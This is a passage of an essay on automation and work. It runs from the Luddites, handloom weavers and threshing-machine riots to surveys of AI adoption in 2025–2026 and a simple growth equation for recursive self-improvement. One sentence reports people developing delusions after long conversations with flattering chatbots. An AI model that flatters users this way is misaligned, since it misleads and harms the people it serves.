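In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) criticized forecasting by extending trends, using the example of devices that send signals directly from the brain to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute this way, and four years later they could send 40, which is about five letters. Enthusiasts extended the trend and concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that if the trend were extended a little further, the computer would transmit our thoughts before we had them.

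His serious point was that the curve left out the limit that mattered. Sending each bit took so much concentration that the procedure was far more tedious than talking. To get around that, researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes, which they can't learn from a trend in bits per minute.

Nordmann also doubted that progress was speeding up. His grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. During her life, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen the birth-control pill, men walking on the Moon "with little to come of it", and computing power doubling every couple of years. A reader replied with a long list of things he had left out, from pacemakers and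 cash machines to container shipping. Such lists depend on what their makers think is important, so they won't settle whether progress has accelerated.

The objection to extrapolation seriously weakens Kurzweil's case, which relies on curves of past technological progress. It weakens Good's argument much less, because that argument requires only a machine that can design a better machine, whether or not technology has been accelerating.

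The experience of Nordmann's grandmother also supports the claim that people absorb new technology. In 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. But as a customer, she could choose when to buy one, while workers can't choose when a machine starts competing for their jobs.

### What the Luddites broke

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, mostly in the first two years. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, traces the name to Ned Lud, who had destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. Threatening letters came from a "General Ludd", but no such general existed. Workers in different regions attacked different machines for different reasons.

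The Luddite movement began in Nottinghamshire among men who knitted stockings on frames. The frame was about two hundred years old by then, so they were not reacting to a new invention. In February and early March 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold broke into workshops, removed small parts called jack-wires without damaging the frames, and left the parts in local churches as leverage. They wanted fair rates, payment in cash instead of goods, properly apprenticed workers, and an end to the use of wide frames to make "cut-ups", a cheap, inferior product. The employers didn't give in, and on 11 March a large crowd gathered in Nottingham to complain. Magistrates dispersed it, and that night some of the crowd destroyed about 60 frames at Arnold. Two weeks later a public meeting condemned the attacks and resolved to restore the old piece rates, which calmed most of the knitters for a while.

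Trade got worse in the autumn, and employers used more wide frames, which let them replace men with lower-paid women. On 10 November a group attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. Someone shot one attacker dead. The rest got in, destroyed every wide frame and left the standard ones alone.

In Yorkshire the Luddites were mostly croppers, highly skilled men who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with huge hand shears. Shearing frames did the same job, and the croppers started smashing them near Huddersfield in February 1812. After the attacks spread to Leeds, most of the frames outside the largest mills were out of action within a fortnight. Croppers had broken some, and frightened owners had disabled others first. In April an assault on a defended mill at Rawfolds failed and two Luddites died. Afterwards a group of croppers murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire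 and Cheshire the main target was the power loom, but machine-breaking was less common there and got mixed up with food riots and campaigns for political reform.

The government used troops and executions to suppress the Luddites. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) points out that the 12,000 troops deployed against them far outnumbered those Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Local officials and employers in Nottingham raised £2,000 for rewards. An Act of February 1812 raised the maximum penalty for frame-breaking from fourteen years' transportation to death. History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement* reports that the authorities hanged 17 Luddites at York in January 1813, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Isolated attacks continued until 1816, but the organised campaign in the clothing trades was over.

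### Bargaining by riot

The historian Hobsbawm argued that most machine-breakers knew exactly what they were doing, and he called machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Workers in the eighteenth century routinely broke looms, burned hayricks or smashed pit machinery to get better wages, without any particular objection to what they destroyed. Hobsbawm wrote partly to defend the early labour movement against the kind of condescension found in the modern use of "Luddite" to mean someone who refuses new technology without thinking about it.

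Machine breaking made sense because the alternatives were poor. An Act of 1799 had banned trade unions and collective bargaining, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. In 1809 Parliament repealed the law against hiring untrained workers in the woollen trades, and a petition said to carry more than 130,000 signatures achieved nothing. Strikes were hard to organise among people working in scattered cottages. Nottingham's town clerk explained in a letter of 1814 that one local firm mostly employed men who owned their frames and could hurt it by stopping work. Most firms, the clerk wrote, rented frames out and so controlled their workers completely, and the most effective weapon against those firms was to destroy the frames.

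Hobsbawm also collected cases in which workers accepted some machines and resisted others. In 1778–80, rioters in Lancashire spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which people could run at home, and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. Printers readily accepted power presses after 1815 but later fought typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade their trade. Coal miners had a reputation for rioting but accepted explosives, because blasting did not change the position of the man at the coalface.

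This reading fits Nottinghamshire very well, but not the Yorkshire croppers, who objected to the shearing frame because it did their job. Hobsbawm classed them separately, as workers hostile to labour-saving machines as such, and thought this hostility had been surprisingly weak overall. Griffin broadly agrees that machine-breaking was rarely a response to novelty, but he questions Hobsbawm's view that it belonged to trades without unions, since Wiltshire cloth workers in 1802 used both unions and machine-breaking. Some Luddites, then, did object to technology, although people now sometimes say they didn't. They objected reasonably, because the machine was about to make a skill they had spent years acquiring worth very little.

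### The Luddite fallacy

Economists use the phrase "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must reduce the number of jobs in the economy as a whole. The standard reply is that when a machine makes something cheaper, somebody has money left over, and spending it creates work elsewhere. The radical journalist William Cobbett made this argument to the machine-breakers in "A Letter to the Luddites" in 1816. Fifteen years later, after riots over threshing machines, he asked whether it wouldn't be better for labourers to do the threshing.

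The reply holds up well for cotton spinning. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. This put many people who spun at home out of work. But the cheap yarn needed weaving, nobody yet had a good weaving machine, and handloom weaving was easy to learn. Thousands took it up, including many former spinners, and from about 1780 to 1800 they earned excellent money.

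The economist David Ricardo had this experience as evidence when he told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had undergone "a considerable change", and wrote in a letter that if machinery could do all the work people now do, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think he probably changed his mind because of what had since happened to the weavers. To show what happened to them, they combined modern estimates of working-class prices with a wage series that a statistician compiled from original records in 1910.

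| British cotton industry | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Their average weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |

Prices changed much less than this, so the weavers' real wages fell by more than half. A parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–25, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

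The first row of the table is the strangest, because the number of handloom weavers rose while their pay collapsed. Some stayed in the trade because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline, but most had no better work to go to. Spinning was already mechanised, factories were not hiring fast enough, and no other industry was booming. In the early 1830s there were still between 200,000 and 250,000 handloom weavers, working perhaps 14 to 16 hours a day.

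Handloom weavers had already lost more than half their pay by 1820, when Britain had only 14,150 power looms, up from about 2,400 in 1813. The early power looms were also hardly faster than a good weaver. Much of the early fall in pay must have come from other causes, such as newcomers crowding into a trade that anyone could enter, and the nearly one-third of a million soldiers who came home looking for work in 1816 and 1817. The power loom did its worst damage later. By the mid-1820s one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms and the handloom trade had no hope of recovering.

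The spinners and the weavers worked in the same industry, often in the same families, within about thirty years of each other. Economists in 1800 could reasonably conclude from spinning that displaced workers soon find other work, but they were generalising from one case, in which the next stage of production, weaving, had not yet been mechanised. The Luddite fallacy may well be a fallacy about the total number of jobs over a century, but a weaver in 1820 was right to worry about his own job.

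### How long wages took to catch up

Weavers were an unlucky group, so their wages can't show how industrialisation treated British workers in general. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, compared national estimates of output per worker with estimates of real wages:

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

For about sixty years the economy became much more productive while the average worker gained very little, and then wages caught up. Allen built an economic model to explain the change. New machines made capital scarce and therefore very profitable, and profits' share of national income roughly doubled, from 20 percent to more than 40. Capitalists saved and invested much of that money. By the middle of the century they had built enough mills, machines and railways to make full use of the new technology,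 and further gains in productivity then raised wages as well.

Engels published his book on the working class in 1845, about when the pause in wage growth was ending. A pessimist who expected the conditions he described in Manchester to last would have failed to imagine how society would change, and would have been as wrong as the pamphleteers who had promised leisure. Allen notes that Ricardo, Malthus and Marx all expected wages to stay flat under capitalism, though their theories differed.

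Other economic historians think Allen exaggerates the pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's wage figures but used newer estimates of output. He found that output per worker rose by only about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, while real wages rose by 12 percent. The gap widened over the next two decades and had nearly closed by 1850. Crafts also found that labour's share of national income hardly changed. This was possible, even with real wages lagging behind output, because the goods workers made, such as cotton cloth, were getting cheaper, but workers spent much of their pay on food and rent, and their wages could not buy much more of those.

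On this account, productivity was growing too slowly to raise wages much, while the population was growing three times as fast as before. Crafts calculates that such population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, so a small rise was quite a good result. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, in *When Did Growth Begin?*, also attribute the stagnation of wages to population growth.

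The dispute matters more for using the period as a warning about who gains from automation than for judging how long adaptation took. Crafts mentions a rival wage series, much more optimistic than Allen's, in which real earnings rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, but even that is about 0.6 percent a year. At that rate, someone who started work in 1780 would have worked a whole career before the industrial revolution made a large difference to what they could buy.

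### The threshing machines

Farm labourers in the south and east of England got less attention than the Luddites but did more damage. Threshing, which meant beating the grain out of the harvested crop by hand, brought in up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830 a gang in Kent began destroying these machines. The first offenders tried got four days in jail, which encouraged other labourers, and the riots spread across most of the country. Threatening letters were signed "Swing".

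Historians had long argued about how far threshing machines caused the riots, because 1830 also brought a bad harvest, revolution in France and widespread poverty. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested the connection across 9,674 parishes. They searched nearly 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, mostly for farms on sale or to let. They also included machines listed in farming surveys. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no known machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with one.

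That comparison alone can't prove that machines caused riots, since farmers might have avoided buying them in places where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were only worth using on wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay because it was hard to work, so clay should have kept machines out regardless of the labourers' mood. Parishes with more clay did have fewer machines, and they had fewer riots in 1830. Before then, clay had made no difference to unrest.

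By this method each extra machine led to about six and a half more riots, which is hard to believe when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably too high because most machines were never advertised in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had a machine advertised, so each machine in the data represents several that were left out. There is still good evidence that the machines led to more riots, but not for this estimate of how many.

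Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. They treat both results as suggestive. People seem to have tolerated machines more easily when they had another way to earn a living.

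The courts were harsh once the government took over. Griffin counts 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported to Australia. Yet the riots partly worked. In many districts, farmers did not return to widespread use of threshing machines until the 1840s, and many landowners began letting small plots to labourers. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology also slowed for decades in the affected areas. That result deserves less weight because the published paper omits it.

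Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers, the weakest group of all, may have been the most effective machine-breakers, but that nobody can tell how much they achieved themselves, because many farmers disliked the machines too. At Hindon in Wiltshire, some farmers left theirs in the open for the mob to find. Riots also delayed machinery in the cloth industry. After the Wiltshire attacks of 1802, most cloth manufacturers there waited several years before installing the new finishing machines. Riots could not keep the machines out for good, and the wage increases that frightened farmers granted in 1830 soon disappeared.

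Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages follow productivity only when workers have some power to claim a share, and when new technology creates new tasks for people as well as taking old ones away. In Britain neither condition held until well into the nineteenth century. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the later rise in wages was partly a political achievement rather than something machinery brings about on its own.

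### Telephone operators and new kinds of work

Twentieth-century records let researchers follow individual workers after machines replaced them. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American telephone operators, who connected calls by hand. Telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of its network. Because it converted cities in different years, Feigenbaum and Gross could compare young women's employment in cities that had just switched and cities that hadn't yet.

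Most of the operators' jobs disappeared, but the young women who next reached working age in those cities were as likely to have a job as those before them. They became secretaries, typists or waitresses, or took kinds of jobs that hadn't existed before. The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them through later censuses and found that after ten years they were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working.

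This adjustment would have looked painless in a city's employment figures. It happened largely because younger women never entered the trade, and the women already in it suffered. The handloom weavers fared worse, because for a long time their children had no growing office sector to enter either.

New occupations eventually appear in large numbers. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor and colleagues compared the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles since 1940 and estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940. They also used patents to separate inventions that help people do a job from inventions that do the job for them. New kinds of work tended to grow out of the first type, while the second slowed their appearance. Until about 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, more of it has been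 in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

The 60 percent figure is good evidence that the supply of jobs isn't fixed. But it covers 78 years, longer than most people's working lives, so the labour market had time to change mainly through young people choosing different work from their parents. Caprettini and Voth contrast mechanical switching, which came in gradually and affected a small part of the workforce, with threshing machines, which took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no new skilled jobs to replace it.

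Societies adapted in all these cases, often over about a generation. Particular people bore most of the hardship, and some of them changed the terms they faced by fighting back. That record supports a forecast that people will cope with a new machine if it leaves them other work and arrives slowly enough for the young to avoid the old trade. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that learns the new trades too, a possibility Ricardo raised in his letter of 1821.

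## How AI has changed ordinary life so far

AI already does some of the work in many trades, so its first years of wide use offer direct evidence of its effects, which the history of looms and telephone exchanges can't. *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, makes the best-known current argument that people will again have decades to adapt. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy slowly. A new AI capability has to pass through several steps before it changes how anyone lives, and the pace of most of those steps depends on how quickly people and institutions adapt.

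### From invention to products to habits

They use *invention* to mean the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the wider spread of use, which can require changes to companies, social norms and laws. The slides for a talk by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each step and a way to measure it. The last column of this table combines the limits he lists there with those in the essay.

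| Step | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing is expensive |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | Systems that can do a task often can't do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn what works; mistakes can be dangerous |
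| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

The argument depends least on the limits on invention. Kapoor and Narayanan say it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the steps after invention would still be slow.

Chess and driving show how much the time needed to develop an AI product can vary. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, with better software allowing more driving and more driving producing better data. This took over two decades because each round had to happen on real roads near real people. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra distinguishes two causes of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and the public may not want to be test subjects. A lot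 of useful knowledge is also unwritten and known only to a company's staff, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, perhaps separately at each company.

AI adoption is slowest where errors hurt people. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They think caution explains much of this. Their example is a tool from the health-software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but it's an awkward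 example of slow adoption, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone exposed the problem.

### Why electric factories took forty years

Electricity is the main historical example in the essay. A better bread oven helps only bakers, as Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, whereas steam power and electricity could change production in almost every industry. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises the economic historian Paul David's figures for the years that followed. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. Electricity took about forty years to supply half of factory power.

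Factories that bought electric motors early didn't gain much. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and stop one without stopping the rest. The change required redesigning the buildings, giving workers more autonomy, and changing how firms hired and trained people. Nobody knew in advance which arrangements would work, so industries had to experiment.

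Productivity growth rose by about five percentage points during the 1920s, and David found that the rise was correlated with the installation of the small motors. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson tells Krugman in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* that big gains take 30 to 40 years to arrive, and that companies usually get them only after rethinking how they do business.

How much of this applies to AI depends on why the factories waited. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had good reason to keep both until they wore out, but an office can start using new software the same afternoon. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outsider's careful reading of the essay, suggests that AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to the job, whereas earlier technologies required people to redesign the job. A company that could give an AI system the same inbox and instructions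 as the employee it replaced would avoid most of the delay David described. Start-ups built around AI might also take customers from firms that reorganise slowly. Electrification is strong evidence that reorganising work takes decades, but it doesn't show whether AI will require as much reorganisation.

### Narayanan's condition

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself. They argued that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

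Narayanan was more guarded in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement. He said that no milestone a company reaches in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that he was not very worried about self-improvement. But he now allows that future impacts could look very different from past ones.

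This exception covers the case that singularity predictions describe. Surveys of how people use AI today can therefore show that the framework describes the present well, but they provide little evidence about what would happen after a runaway.

### Who uses AI, and for how long

Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, based on nationally representative American surveys, reports that in August 2026, 60.8 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs. Workers used AI for 5.3 percent of all work hours and saved an estimated 2.1 percent. In a forty-hour week, that is about two hours of use and fifty minutes saved per worker, averaged over everyone, including those who don't use AI at work. Those who do use it for roughly 13 percent of their hours, or about five hours a week.

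AI's share of work hours has clearly grown since August 2024, when it was between 0.5 and 3.5 percent. Growth since late 2025 is harder to see. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that 40.7 percent of workers used it in November 2025 and 45.2 percent in May 2026, when it took up 6.3 percent of work hours. Both the share of workers and the share of hours were lower in August 2026. Summer holidays or a quirk of one survey may explain the drop, but the share of workers using AI was no higher than in November, even though the systems had improved enormously.

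Other surveys give different numbers. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28 percent of American employees use AI at least weekly. The European Central Bank put the figure for employed people in the euro area at 44 percent, with about 18 percent using it daily, according to *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (Business Quarter, 2026). Much of the gap probably comes from how each survey chose people and worded its questions. The highest figure comes from a technology-industry lobby group. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) reports that 75 percent of American adults had used generative AI, up from 45 percent two years earlier. That figure includes people who had used it only once, but 30 percent said they used it every day.

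The tracker also reports that generative AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time personal computers took. Kapoor and Narayanan had already objected to an earlier version of this comparison, because computers were expensive in the 1980s while chatbots can be free, and because counting users ignores how many hours they spend using the technology. Both objections seem fair, and they make it hard to say whether people are adopting AI faster than usual.

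In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they regularly did and which they used AI for. Use was highest in data analysis, interpretation and writing, and lowest in personal services and manual work. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half the workers use it. Clerical workers used it less than predicted from their tasks, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. People with more freedom over how they work used it more. In a Gallup survey described by Kemp (2026) in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most noticed no change in how much they worked with others or how hard they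 had to think.

All these surveys count human time, which suits a tool better than a system that works alone. If somebody spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent that then writes software all night, the surveys count only the ten minutes. AI companies' revenue has kept growing while the share of workers using AI has barely moved, so existing users are probably giving AI more work.

### Productivity and jobs

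*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, though average use was only an hour and a half a week.

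This doesn't necessarily conflict with the time savings in the American surveys. A saving of 2 percent is easy to miss in one firm's accounts, and workers may spend the saved time on breaks. In another survey, described in arpitrage's *7. AI*, firms perceived larger gains than they had achieved. The researchers attributed the gap to revenue arriving late, but managers could also be overestimating how much AI helps.

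The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7 percent, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' productivity forecast amounts to less than half a percent a year, which would be useful but far from a singularity. These forecasts predate most of the advances of 2026.

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The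 count could be too high or too low, because an executive may blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak, while a firm that quietly stops replacing people who leave never announces a layoff. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its trend, so AI may have added more jobs than those layoffs removed, though probably few of the people laid off moved into construction.

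Researchers studying particular groups of workers disagree. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed useful and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers reported being more productive, but the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 1 percent. According to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while older workers in the same occupations gained jobs. The losses occurred where AI did tasks for people, not where it helped people do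 them, and wages hardly changed.

Both could be right. If firms keep their current staff and hire fewer beginners, the average worker's pay and hours stay the same while young people struggle to get hired. Among the telephone operators, by contrast, the existing staff suffered.

It is harder to be sure that AI caused the American decline. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when interest rates were also rising steeply and technology companies were ending a hiring spree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues are also among the researchers who have used chatbot logs to estimate which occupations use AI. Bick and colleagues think such estimates are probably inaccurate, because the software that sorts conversations into tasks has no information about the user's occupation. For example, it would label both a lawyer's request to polish a contract and a manager's request to fix a report as editing written material.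 More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations got that label, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list editing as a task.

Two further American studies had conflicting results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* found higher earnings in the more exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment. Dominski and Lee, using the government's main household survey, found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours where exposure had increased. Since studies of the same labour market disagree on whether the effect is positive or negative, the average effect is probably still small.

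Radiology shows that AI's capabilities can be a poor guide to its effect on jobs. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He has since withdrawn the prediction. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that it employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan says the profession's growth doesn't seem to be explained by anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, and he wonders whether a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

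### Four good projects out of ten

Kapoor and Narayanan warned against judging AI's usefulness by exam results. An earlier AI system reportedly scored among the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but answering bar questions isn't what lawyers do at work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, largely avoids this problem. It gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent and the next-best systems in its comparison scored about 21 percent.

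This figure is the strongest evidence on record against the view that AI is improving only at tests. But the best system is still unreliable. A client who gave it ten projects would get about four good ones back, and would have to inspect all ten to find them. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work because they start with a written brief and end with a delivered file, while the work of a nurse or an office manager rarely does either.

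Nearly all the evidence on jobs and productivity predates this result. The American payroll figures stop in mid-2025, when the best agents would have failed about 97 percent of these projects. The studies measured what happened when workers got helpful but limited chatbots. We will need a few years of data to learn what employers do with systems that complete whole projects.

### The calm, and how to read it

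The historian of technology Lee Vinsel thinks the adoption of AI has been so ordinary that it is boring. He made the case to a conference of historians in November 2026, in a talk published by How to Think About Technology as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). Drawing on decades of sociology, he describes adoption as a social process of spreading information and learning. Hype encourages people to experiment. A few early adopters show others what is possible, and the others try it, keep what works for them and abandon the rest. Most people wait until a tool is plainly useful and easy to explain. Vinsel calls himself a slow adopter, but he says historians now know that AI tools are useful for their research.

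The survey evidence fits Vinsel's account well. People doing very similar work differ greatly in whether they use AI, as one would expect if each learns from colleagues and experience. The account works less well when a manager orders staff to use a tool. Vinsel treats the manager as the adopter in that case, but one manager can change the work of thousands of people before they have learned anything about the tool.

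AI's effects on life outside work have been harder to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by the delusions that some people developed after long conversations with flattering chatbots, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not arrive. They regard such surprises as normal for a powerful technology. AI can therefore have unusual effects even if its adoption follows the usual pattern.

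A believer in the singularity can accept everything Vinsel says. Altman thinks the singularity will happen bit by bit, and he expects wonders to become routine. From any point on an exponential curve, growth looks steep ahead and flat behind. If Altman is right, people in the middle of a singularity would be calm, complain about their chatbots and go to work. Sceptics expect the same behaviour, so observing it can't favour either side.

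This means daily life can neither refute nor support Altman's view. Some bolder forecasts are easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 or 20 percent within one to five years. With unemployment at 4 percent, the early end of that timeline looks wrong, but it runs until 2030. Totals can also change late, as von Foerster's population figures did.

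### Observations that would separate the two views

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends on most work being more like driving than chess, in that an AI has to practise it in public to learn it. If developers trained an AI in a lab and it performed well from its first day in hospitals or warehouses, without a long series of field trials, Kapoor and Narayanan's proposed limit on product development would be wrong. This would be the earliest useful evidence against their argument, and it could appear years before economic statistics changed.

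Another test would be the delay between AI becoming able to do a job and firms using it for that job. If firms must reorganise first, AI could score 80 or 90 percent on the Remote Labor Index while its share of work rises slowly over many years. If AI can fit itself into existing jobs, its use should jump soon after it becomes reliable, first in new companies and then in older ones losing business to them. The fairest place to look would be occupations where the law doesn't restrict AI, since slow change in a field like medicine might only be due to regulation.

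Fast economic growth alone would be weak evidence of a singularity. Electrification raised productivity growth by several percentage points in the 1920s, and the essay treats electricity as a normal technology, so a boom of that size would fit both views. Growth that kept accelerating year after year, as AI took over more of the work of improving production, would not fit the essay's view.

Falling employment among young office workers also fits both views, because ordinary technologies have displaced people before. What happens to the replacement work is more informative. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that as machines take over tasks, people will move to tasks machines don't yet do, and will spend more and more of their work telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. If firms give that supervision to AI too, and perform better as a result, people will have lost the work that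 was supposed to replace their old work. Surveys could track this by asking how many hours AI systems work for each hour a person spends checking them.

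## When self-improvement would run away, in theory

Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement matters only if the process can run away. Good left that open because he didn't say how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Economists and computer scientists have since put both into equations, which show what a runaway would require.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

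The simplest version is

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A is an AI system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The power p matters most, because it determines how much a better system speeds up its own improvement. When A doubles, the speed of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^p, which is about 1.4 if p is 0.5, exactly 2 if p is 1, and about 2.8 if p is 1.5.

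Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,026 | – |

With p below 1, capability never stops growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p equal to 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic and ends in a mathematical singularity. For p = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at two years. The first doubling takes about seven months, the second five, and the third three and a half. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into two years. Von Foerster's population curve followed the same kind of equation, with p at about 2.

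Small differences in p near 1 matter enormously, but only much later. If p is 0.99, 1 or 1.01, capability after two years is 7.2, 7.4 or 7.5. No measurement of AI capability is precise enough to tell those apart, yet capability becomes infinite after a hundred years if p is 1.01 and stays finite at the other two values.

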